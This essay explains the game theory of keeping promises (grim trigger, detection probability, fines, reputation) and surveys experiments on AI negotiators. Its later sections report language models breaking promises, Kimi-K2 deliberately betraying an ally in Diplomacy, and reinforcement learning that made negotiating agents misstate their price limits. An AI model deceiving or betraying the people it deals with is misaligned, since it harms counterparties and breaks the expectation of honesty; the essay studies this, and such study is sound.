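# Commitment enforcement, sanctions and reputation as incentives for honest agent negotiation

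## When is it worth keeping a promise that nobody can force you to keep?

When AI agents negotiate with each other or with people, they agree on what each side will do, but the agreement alone doesn't make them do it. An agent can agree to share a resource and then take all of it, or accept a truce and then attack, and there may be no court to enforce the agreement. One response is to train agents to value keeping their word. Another is to detect deviations (actions that violate an agreement the agent has made) and answer them with sanctions, which lower the deviator's payoff. An agent that foresees a sanction has a selfish reason to be honest. Since the 1950s, game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has had an account of when such threats work. It could be tested on language models only decades later.

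### A promise with nothing behind it

Two agents talk and agree to cooperate. Then each chooses in private, without seeing the other's choice. They earn points as follows, with the first agent's score given first:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same numbers that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language models. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each tempted to confess and incriminate the other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had tried out the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker devised the story to explain it to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

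If the partner keeps the agreement, an agent earns 3 points by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If the partner breaks it, the agent earns 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the agreement, or defecting, earns more in both cases, so two agents that care only about their own points both defect and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 2 if both had kept the agreement. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

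The conversation beforehand was cheap talk, meaning that it bound nobody and changed none of these payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be worth believing and give two tests for a message about the speaker's plans. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once believed, it gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the second restaurant" passes both tests when the speaker wants to dine with the listener. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both. An agent gains two points from its partner's cooperation whatever it plans to do itself, so an honest agent and a liar have equal reason to want to be believed. If the partner does believe the promise and cooperates, the agent still gets 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so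 being believed gives it no reason to keep its word.

The argument above is about an agent that counts only points. Farrell and Rabin remark, however, that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and that for moderate stakes they often act as if mutual cooperation were itself rewarding.

### A promise with a future behind it

David Hume described the same predicament in the eighteenth century. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each could use the other's help. Neither expects the other to return the favour, so each works alone and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". This reasoning holds if the exchange happens once, but neighbours usually have another harvest the next year, and a farmer who cheats this year may find that nobody will help him then.

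Suppose that after every round the two agents play again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Each agent can now respond to how its partner has treated it, which is called direct reciprocity. In the simplest version, the grim-trigger strategy, an agent cooperates until the first deviation and never cooperates again after it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash had already described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the experiment, and noted that it forms an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

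An agent facing a grim-trigger partner has two totals to compare. If it always keeps the agreement, it expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If it deviates now, it collects 3. The partner defects from then on, the agent's best reply is to defect as well, and it earns 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the value in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, honesty is worth 10 points and deviation 7. Waiting to cheat later doesn't help, because δ is constant and the same comparison applies in every round.

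The same threshold of 1/2 appears in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005), where the payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 10 for a lone deviator and 0 for mutual defection. The threshold is 1/2 whenever the one-time gain from deviating equals the loss in each later round, and it changes if the two differ. Grim trigger is also the heaviest punishment one player can inflict in this game, so if it fails to deter, a milder strategy fails too. If it succeeds, a milder strategy may also work. At δ = 0.8, the deviator loses an expected 0.8 points from one round of mutual defection, which is too little to cancel a gain of 1. Two rounds bring the expected loss to 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is enough to cancel it.

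Repetition with grim trigger makes the promise "I will cooperate" self-committing, because an agent that expects its partner to play grim trigger does best to play it too. But the promise still isn't self-signaling. An agent that plans to cheat in the first round expects 7 points if its partner believes the promise, and 5 if the partner doesn't and defects from the start. An agent that plans to cheat therefore makes the promise too, so hearing it remains poor evidence that the agent will cooperate. Farrell and Rabin show this with two firms that invite each other to restrict output. They add that the invitation would become self-signaling if the punishment left the cheat worse off than if the firms had never cooperated. In the example here, a wronged partner can't punish a cheat that severely, because an agent that defects always earns at least 1 point a round.

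### When a deviation can go unnoticed

So far we have assumed that the victim notices every deviation. In the bare game it could hardly miss one, because it gets 0 points instead of the 2 it expected. Outside the game, an agent might agree not to undercut a rival's price and then undercut it in private deals. The rival may see only that its sales have fallen, which could have several causes. Let q be the probability that a deviation is detected before the next round. If it is detected, both agents know and grim trigger begins; otherwise, cooperation continues. The model leaves out false accusations and other noisy signals, which would mean that punishment lowers payoffs even among honest agents.

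Take an agent that considers deviating once and then returning to the agreement. Its gain now is the difference between deviating and cooperating, here 3 − 2 = 1. Its loss in each later round, if caught, is the difference between cooperation and mutual defection, here 2 − 1 = 1. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ), and the loss arrives only with probability q. The agent therefore keeps its word when

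gain now ≤ q × δ/(1 − δ) × loss per later round.

At δ = 0.8, the agents can expect four more rounds, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ 4q and q must be at least 1/4. The threshold is the same for an agent that cheats until caught, because it faces the same choice after every unnoticed deviation. With q = 1/2, one deviation is worth 9 points and cheating until caught is worth about 8.3, both less than the 10 points for honesty. With q = 1/10, both are worth more than honesty, at 10.6 points for one deviation and about 12.1 for cheating until caught.

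| Continuation probability δ | Expected later rounds | Total for keeping the agreement | Total for deviating, if always noticed | Lowest q that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0.11 |

The condition multiplies the chance of detection by the weight of the future, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Agents that will deal with each other for a long time can tolerate weak monitoring, while those that will soon part need to see nearly everything. When detection is certain (q = 1), the condition has the same form as one that Kolotilin and Li (2020) derive in *Relational Communication* for an informed adviser and a decision-maker who meet repeatedly and can pay each other. In their model, the decision-maker's temptation must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times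 the surplus that the relationship creates over what the two would get if it broke down.

The size of the temptation matters as much as either probability. Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), describes a game in which Rowena can split a sum evenly with Colin each year, for 10 each, or take 100 and leave him 1. If she takes the 100, Colin can cancel the division in later years, so that both get nothing. Rowena would gain 90 once and then lose 10 a year, so splitting evenly is worthwhile for her only if she expects at least nine more years, which means a δ of 0.9 or higher. Aumann treats δ as patience rather than the chance of another meeting, but the arithmetic is the same. An agent that cares little about later payoffs is therefore as hard to deter as one that will soon leave.

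### Will the victim carry out the threat?

The condition assumes that punishment follows detection, but Colin's case shows why this needs an argument. If Rowena turns greedy despite his threat, he loses the 1 he would otherwise have had each year he cancels the division, and Rowena may expect him to give up. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind in which each strategy is still a best reply after any history, including those in which somebody has already cheated.

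Grim trigger passes this test in the prisoner's dilemma because once both agents expect defection, each wants to defect anyway. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, generally fails it. If two tit-for-tat agents are playing at δ = 0.8 and one defects once, retaliating as the strategy requires leads them to take turns exploiting each other, and the victim can expect about 8.3 points from then on. It can expect 10 if it lets the defection go, so a clever partner would not believe the threat to retaliate.

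When punishing does hurt the punisher, the theory's remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe the resulting sequence, in which the threat of punishment at the next level enforces the punishment at each level. Aumann gives the example of a speeding driver who doesn't offer a bribe because he fears the policeman will report it, while the policeman would refuse one because he fears the driver will report him. The scheme works in theory but demands a lot of the agents, who have to keep track of who owed a punishment to whom.

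### Why a known last round unravels the arrangement

Now suppose both agents know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, both defect whatever has happened before, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone. In the ninth, both know they will defect in the tenth regardless of what happens in this round, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and each earlier one, back to the first. The threat that was worth 3 points at δ = 0.8 is now worth nothing, and the same would be true if they knew they would play a hundred rounds or a thousand.

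An uncertain end does not solve the problem if players know the latest date the game can end. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that will stop at some unknown date before a fixed time T from one that has a constant chance of stopping after each round. When there is a fixed limit, the time left shrinks toward zero and the backward argument can start from T. With a constant chance of stopping, an agent that has already played fifty rounds can expect as many more as it did at the outset. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tell their models only the chance of another round, although they actually stop after fifteen rounds and weight the scores to match.

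The backward argument predicts human behavior poorly. In long games of fixed length, people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds, and Nash doubted that anyone would reason back through a hundred moves. Theorists have since shown that a small doubt about whether the partner is fully rational can be enough to delay betrayal until late in the game. The argument could predict AI agents' behavior more accurately as their reasoning improves, which is a concern for anyone who gives them a task with a stated number of turns.

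### What the folk theorem gives

The general result is the folk theorem, which implies that repetition can replace an enforceable contract. In a game repeated without a known end, any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium, provided the players care enough about the future. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium with two players. With more players, their proof needs a further condition that makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment.

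The threat of permanent defection can also sustain bad contracts. In the running example, each agent can guarantee itself 1 point a round. If one agent exploits the other every third round, the exploited agent still averages 1.33, which is more than the guaranteed 1, so the threat can keep it in the arrangement if δ is high enough. The same kind of threat can sustain an agreement between two sellers to cheat their customers.

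Enforcement makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it, because universal defection also remains an equilibrium. If the partner is going to defect in every round, an agent that cooperates gets 0 instead of 1, so neither gains by cooperating alone. At δ = 0.8, each earns 5 points instead of the 10 they could have had. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain cooperation when δ is high enough, but they also note that unconditional defection remains an equilibrium. Rasmusen goes further, arguing that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, since practically any behaviour does.

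Cheap talk can therefore still be useful. When many equilibria are available, agents have to settle on one, and a proposal to cooperate identifies a good one even if a cheat would make the same proposal. Farrell and Rabin suspect that such talk often helps, and note that competition law forbids rivals to discuss prices for much the same reason.

The theorem also doesn't show how actual agents choose. When Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation hardly changed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, all from 2024 and 2025 and since overtaken by newer models. The result is weak evidence that models ignore δ, because every value tested was above 1/2, where keeping the agreement is worthwhile anyway. A test below that threshold, at δ = 0.3 for example, would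 be more informative.

### Who does the punishing

In every case so far, the victim has punished the deviator. This needs no institutions, but the same two agents must meet again and the victim must find out about the deviation.

Later partners can punish the deviator instead if it has a reputation, meaning a record of its past conduct that they can see and act on. Treating a partner according to how it has treated others is called indirect reciprocity. The deterrence condition still applies, but q is now the chance that the deviation enters the record and the next partner reads it, and δ is the chance that the deviator deals again with anyone who reads it. An agent can then have reason to be honest with a stranger it will never see again. However, partners may be unwilling to punish. Refusing to cooperate with a known cheat may leave a partner worse off or look like cheating on its own record,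 so each would rather leave the task to the others. Benefiting from the order that punishment creates while leaving others to do the punishing is called second-order free-riding.

A third party may also punish deviators. If a court or a platform fines them, the condition becomes gain now ≤ q × fine. With a gain of 1, a fine of 1 is enough if every deviation is detected, but the fine has to be 4 if only one deviation in four is detected. The condition doesn't depend on future rounds, so a fine works in the last round as well as in the first. A large enough fine can also leave a cheat worse off than if it had never promised anything, which the victim could not do. Aumann points to national courts as the ordinary case and to relations between states as the case where no such authority exists. Agents can also do without fines by handing their decisions to a mediator, a third party that follows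 a rule known in advance. In one design that Tewolde and colleagues analyse, the mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all agents delegate, but defects on behalf of those who did if any agent holds out. An agent that holds out then earns at most 1 in that round instead of 2.

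## Do AI agents keep their word when nothing punishes them?

Sanctions, reputations and fines would be unnecessary if agents kept their promises without them. Game theory predicts that an agent that maximizes only its own score will break a promise whenever doing so raises that score and nobody will respond. People are more honest than this, as Farrell and Rabin noted, and language models might be too, because they learn from human writing. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they often aren't, although some of the broken promises look like mistakes and others harm nobody.

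### Promises that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on one-round games in which three to five players announce what they will do, see each other's announcements and then act in private. In three of the games, players make a yes-or-no choice: whether to volunteer for a costly task, whether to order an expensive dish when the group splits the bill, or whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. In the other three, they pick a number from 0 to 5, which represents a catch of fish from a shared lake, a contribution to a common fund, or an amount of effort for a joint project.

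Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them. They went through the possible combinations and told each model what it and the others had announced, so that every model faced the same incentives to break its word. In the prompt, they also told each model to maximise its payout. They ran each case five times per model and used the most common answer.

On average the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. An agent that ignored its own announcement would deviate 50% of the time in a two-option game, because the experiment pairs each situation with both possible announcements, and 83% of the time in a six-option game. Over the six games that averages 66.7%. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly these rates in every game, so its announcements had no visible effect on how often its actions matched them. Most of the other models were within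 13 percentage points of 66.7%.

Only Qwen3-30B deviated much less, at 29.4%. It kept every promised contribution to the common fund, but it also kept promises that benefited no one. In the joint project, the group's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so a high effort is wasted if another player has announced zero. In about four-fifths of all cases in that game, Qwen3-30B kept to its announcement even though another choice would have earned it more without lowering the group's reward. It may have been keeping its word deliberately, or it may have failed to work out which choice would earn more.

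Shi and colleagues sort deviations into four kinds by who gains, assuming everyone else does what they announced. They then measure how often the models chose each kind when it was available.

| Kind of deviation | Agent's own payoff | Result for the group | Average rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
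| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Some win-win deviations are hard to object to. In one case, three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The tested model has said it will catch two, and the others have said four each, so if all three keep their word, they get nothing. If the model catches one fish instead of two, the lake survives and all three keep their catch.

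Other deviations labelled win-win look more like free-riding. In the volunteering game, a volunteer earns 0, a player who leaves the task to someone else earns 1, and everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. If two players have promised to volunteer and one withdraws, the withdrawal counts as win-win because the task still gets done. But if both withdraw for this reason, everyone loses 5.

Enforcement is mainly meant to prevent selfish deviations, and the models differed widely in how often they made them. In the common-fund game, the fund multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits the total equally, so in a group of four each token returns only 0.375 to the player who gave it. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B deviated in 83% of cases, the same rate as an agent that always contributed nothing, whatever it had announced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated in 42% to 49% of cases, depending on group size.

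Some deviations were simply errors. In the three-player bar game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did the opposite of what it had announced, and half of these reversals cost it money.

### Did the models notice that they were breaking a promise?

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to classify the models' stated reasoning for 20,428 deviations. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. Another 30% acknowledged a change of plan in neutral terms, and 16% either openly described the deviation as breaking a promise or reasoned about it strategically. In one that openly described a broken promise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

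| Model | Cases in which it deviated | Deviations explained without mentioning the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The table shows little connection between how often a model broke its promises and how often it mentioned them in its explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano broke their promises about equally often, but GPT-5-nano left the promise out of its explanation three times as often.

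Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on behaviour, because the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", so a model could have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it, and because OpenAI filters the reasoning its models show. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's stated reasoning supports keeping its promise to catch no fish, but it is recorded as catching five.

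If the conclusion is right and the agent simply picks the action with the highest payoff, a large enough fine should make it keep its promise. In the four-player restaurant game, ordering the expensive dish earns the agent 3.5 more, so a fine of 4 would be enough if it were always imposed. Shi and colleagues leave such penalties to future work.

### Is breaking an assigned promise the same as breaking one's own?

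Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own as well, but this doesn't follow, because an agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it wants to keep. In the fishing game, it could announce the catch it already planned, which would lower the deviation rate. But an agent that plans to give nothing to the common fund has a reason to promise five tokens if that encourages the others to give, which would raise its deviation rate. The experiment can't show whether agents would more often choose announcements they plan to keep or ones meant to mislead.

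The instructions also matter. The prompt told the models to maximise their payout and never asked them to keep their word, so a model that broke its word was following its instructions. A person handed a card that read "you publicly announced: catch 2 fish" might not feel bound by it either.

The experiment shows that most of these models gave little weight to a statement made in their name when they were instructed to maximise their payoff. This matters in practice if an agent has to honour commitments made by its owner or an earlier agent. Testing whether models keep their own promises requires a different setting, in which they negotiate freely.

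### Promises that models make for themselves

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, often in private, and then submit their moves in secret, so any of them can promise help and attack instead. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general-purpose language models play it without special training. They compared four of the models' promises with their moves over eight games each, with the tested model always playing France. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. A victim could retaliate on a later turn, but nobody had programmed the other players to do so.

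Two copies of GPT-4o were used to count the promises France kept and broke. The first identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (including non-aggression pacts), neutrality, joint attacks, and support for another player. The second compared the promises with France's next set of orders and marked each as kept or broken.

The first copy was told to look for implicit as well as explicit agreements, so a message that began "Let's" or "We should" could count as a promise. Conditional offers could count too, and the second copy was not told to check whether the other player had met the condition. Both choices could inflate the betrayal rate.

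To test the method, Duffy and colleagues compared three GPT-4o judges on 50 messages. The judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They were also the same model at different randomness settings, so they could agree and all be wrong.

Another problem is that a failure to act counted as a broken promise. A player who promises support has to write a correct order for it, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. If a model still had no valid order after another attempt, the software ordered the unit to stay where it was. An ally that tried to help but wrote an invalid order therefore looked the same as one that deliberately broke its promise.

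The betrayal rates for each type of promise suggest that this matters:

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as an emerging understanding of which promises require a sacrifice to keep. But a player who did nothing would keep every promise of neutrality and break every promise of support, so passivity and error would produce much the same pattern. With the basic prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. The rates of broken neutrality promises are probably the better guide to betrayal, since breaking one usually takes a deliberate move. They range from about 10% to 30%, well below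 the headline rates.

Some of the betrayals were deliberate. In one game Kimi-K2, as France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew its armies. Italy complied, and France later invaded anyway. Kimi-K2's private diary shows that it planned the attack to weaken Italy in the south and prepare for further expansion. The standard prompt had told the players to expand aggressively, so here too the instructions favoured betrayal.

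Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had faced the same difficulty when they assessed Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that Meta introduced in 2022. They count a commitment as broken when a player commits to an action and then doesn't take it. They point out that this isn't necessarily a lie, because the player may have made an honest mistake or changed its plan without telling anyone. In two dozen games with people, Cicero was less deceptive than the human players and still won nearly every game, mostly through better tactics. An agent can therefore win at Diplomacy without deceiving more than its rivals do, at least if it is much stronger at the rest of the game.

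### What training for one's own payoff does

Of the models in these experiments, only Cicero, which Meta built for Diplomacy, was specially trained for the game it played. But developers may want to train a negotiating agent to get better deals. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. If false statements bring better prices, training can make the agent more likely to produce them, even if nobody intended it.

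*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with a buyer and a seller who exchange messages and price offers. Each has a private limit, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. If the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, a deal at $1.25 gives the buyer three-quarters of the available gain and the seller one-quarter. The trained agent's reward was its share of the gain, or nothing if there was no deal, regardless of what it said in its messages.

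Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, without extra training, in games where one side knew both sides' price limits and the other had only a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, rated how honest each agent was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for openness even against the agent's own interest, with 2 as neutral. The better-informed side scored low, averaging between 1.0 and 1.3. In another game, where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 as seller gave a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

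They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using its own share of the gain as the reward. When they trained it as the buyer, its honesty rating fell by about 0.35 points and its prices improved by 45% of the available gain. When they trained it as the seller, its honesty rating fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the training algorithm. The seller with the larger fall pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal. That seller's rate of closing deals also fell by 28 percentage points.

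In another test, Miceli-Barone and colleagues blocked the messages and left only the price offers. The trained buyer lost nearly all of its price advantage. The trained seller kept its advantage on the deals it made, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The buyer seems to have learned to use language to get a better price, while the seller relied on aggressive offers.

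False statements may not fully explain the lower honesty ratings. In one example, a model trained in both roles at once wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only its offers had become more extreme. The ratings of some untrained sellers also fell by about 0.1 when they faced a trained buyer, which suggests that the judge reacted partly to how the negotiation went. That drop is much smaller than the drops among the trained agents, and honesty ratings from a second judge, GLM 5.2, also fell. The result comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect in a stronger model is unknown.

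*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents similar training as a success. "Verifiable" means that a program can calculate the reward from the outcome, without a person rating the conversation. The buyer, a version of Qwen3-30B, received a higher reward the further the final price fell below its budget, and a penalty for offering more than the budget. By the end of training, its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

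Liu and colleagues say the agent learned sophisticated persuasion. In their sample dialogue, it has $56 to spend, opens at $10 and later tells the seller, "$30? I can go no higher." It gets the item for $30. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its full $56 on the next turn. Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty, so one dialogue can't show how common such false statements became. But the agent gets the same reward for a false statement as for a true one that leads to the same price.

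### When nobody acts on a bad reputation

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether dishonest negotiators do better. Thirteen language models negotiated with each other in scenarios from business-school courses, such as a job offer or the price of a service. Language-model judges then checked the transcripts for lies without knowing which model had written what. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4.

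Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of what was being divided. Lying one standard deviation more than the opponent was associated with a share 1.9 percentage points larger. The judges also gave each negotiator a reputation score, and a reputation one standard deviation better than the opponent's was associated with a share 1.8 points smaller.

These are only associations. A negotiator that bargains hard may win a larger share and seem less cooperative to the judge, even if it never lies. The effects are also small, and there are exceptions. Grok 4 was competitive while lying less than most, and GPT-5 had one of the best reputation scores and was the strongest negotiator when price was the only issue.

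The reputation score could not deter cheating, because it was a judgement made afterwards that no later partner saw. A model with a poor score entered its next negotiation on the same terms as one with a good score, so a model could not recover in later negotiations anything it gave up to earn a good reputation.

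## What does an agent gain by breaking agreements in Diplomacy?

DeepMind ran the founding experiment on this question before language models could play Diplomacy. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) wrote every agreement as an exact set of permitted moves, then programmed some agents to respect these limits and others to ignore them. The researchers therefore didn't have to judge what an agent had promised or whether it had broken the promise on purpose, as they would with a language model.

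These agents are not language models and do not communicate in sentences. The results show how much more often an agent wins if it breaks its word, but not how inclined an AI agent is to do so, because the programmers decided which agents would deviate.

### How the game works

In Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer finished designing in 1954, seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Thirty-four provinces on the map are supply centres, and a power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. A player who controls 18 centres wins. *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) explains that twelve centres are unoccupied at the start, and that once the players have taken these, a power can grow only at another's expense.

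All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a lone defender. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the first. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example. If France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich, neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont in the same turn, the support fails and Burgundy stays empty, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

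The two would have to arrange this in the talks before the turn, because orders stay secret until all players reveal them together. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), even a written agreement doesn't bind the players who made it. If Italy promises the attack and then keeps its army in Piedmont, Germany finds out only when France is already in Burgundy.

### Silent agents that learn to make contracts

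Kramár and colleagues started with agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained for a version of Diplomacy without communication. Each agent uses two neural networks. The policy network proposes plausible moves, where a move is a set of orders for all of a player's units. The value network estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Both networks first learned from records of human games and then improved through reinforcement learning.

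A turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of moves, far too many to check, so an agent samples possible moves for itself and the other six players. It works out the positions that each of its own sampled moves would lead to, averages the value network's estimates for each move, and picks the move with the highest average. It simulates only one turn, so later events affect its choice only through those estimates.

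Kramár and colleagues left both networks unchanged and added a way to make contracts. Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of legal moves available to two players this turn. A contract is a pair (R₁, R₂), where R₁ ⊆ A₁ and R₂ ⊆ A₂ are the moves each player may still make. A player deviates if it makes a legal move outside its restricted set. In one example, Red may not move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move a unit from Brest to Gascony. Both can move their other units freely.

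A program can check such a contract exactly. Each contract covers only the next turn, so two players who want a lasting peace have to renew it every turn.

In the first experiments, contracts were binding, so an agent with a contract chose only among the moves the contract allowed. Kramár and colleagues tested these agents, which they call Baseline Negotiators, under two protocols, or sets of rules for reaching a contract.

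### Deciding whether to propose peace

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is peace. It forbids each player from moving into a province that the other's units occupy, entering or holding a supply centre that the other owns, or helping anyone else do either. Each agent decides separately whether to propose peace to each of the other six, and two agents have a contract if both propose it. An agent can be at peace with several others in the same turn and must then respect all of those contracts.

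The agents decide by a method called Restriction Simulation Sampling. France, for example, would consider peace with Germany as follows:

1. It samples unrestricted moves for all seven players, works out the resulting positions, and averages its own estimated chance of winning.
2. It returns to the same samples, replaces only the French and German moves that would break the peace, and averages again.
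3. It proposes peace if the second average is higher.

Because the samples are otherwise the same, random differences in what the other five players do can't distort the comparison. If France estimates its chance of winning at 15% without peace and 17% with it, France proposes peace. Germany makes its own calculation, so the two make peace only when both expect to gain. The method assumes that no other pair makes a deal in the same turn, which is often false but keeps the calculation manageable.

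### Choosing among more detailed deals

The Propose-Choose protocol allows far more specific contracts. Each one fixes the orders for every unit on both sides, so each restricted set contains a single move. Each agent may first propose one contract to every other agent. It then chooses one of the contracts it has proposed or received, and a contract takes effect only if both parties choose it. An agent can also accept either of the two proposals between itself and a partner, and if the two agents rank them differently, one is picked at random.

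Each agent ends up with at most one contract per turn, so seven players can make no more than three. They have to compete for partners, and an agent that proposes a lopsided deal will probably lose its partner to someone with a better offer.

Agents find good offers with a method called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling. An agent samples moves for itself and for a possible partner, then shortlists those that look promising for both, giving more weight to its own chances. It then pairs every move on one list with every move on the other, so two lists of ten would give a hundred possible contracts.

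To rank them, the agent uses the Nash bargaining product, from John Nash's theory of how two people should divide a gain that they can make only together:

(v₁ − b₁) × (v₂ − b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the contract, and b₁ and b₂ are their chances without it. A negative gain counts as zero. Suppose France and Germany are considering two deals, with these invented numbers:

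| | France's chance of winning | Germany's chance of winning | Gains in percentage points | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10% | 20% | | |
| Deal A | 18% | 22% | 8 and 2 | 16 |
| Deal B | 14% | 25% | 4 and 5 | 20 |

Deal A has the larger total gain, 10 points against 9, but most of it goes to France. Deal B has the higher product and divides the gain more evenly, so Germany has more reason to accept it.

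Germany's fallback without the deal also depends on the deals it could sign with other players. The agents estimate this by simulating negotiations among all seven players. Each pair provisionally settles on its best deal, each player takes its best deal with another partner as its new fallback, and the calculation repeats. If Germany could reach 23% through a deal with Italy, deal A would leave it worse off, and deal A's product would fall to zero. Deal B would still score 4 × 2 = 8.

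### What contracts are worth when everyone keeps them

Kramár and colleagues played Baseline Negotiators against silent agents in every mixture, from one negotiator to six, and measured win rates over 10,000 games. A negotiator won up to 2.49 times as often as a silent agent under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each had more potential partners.

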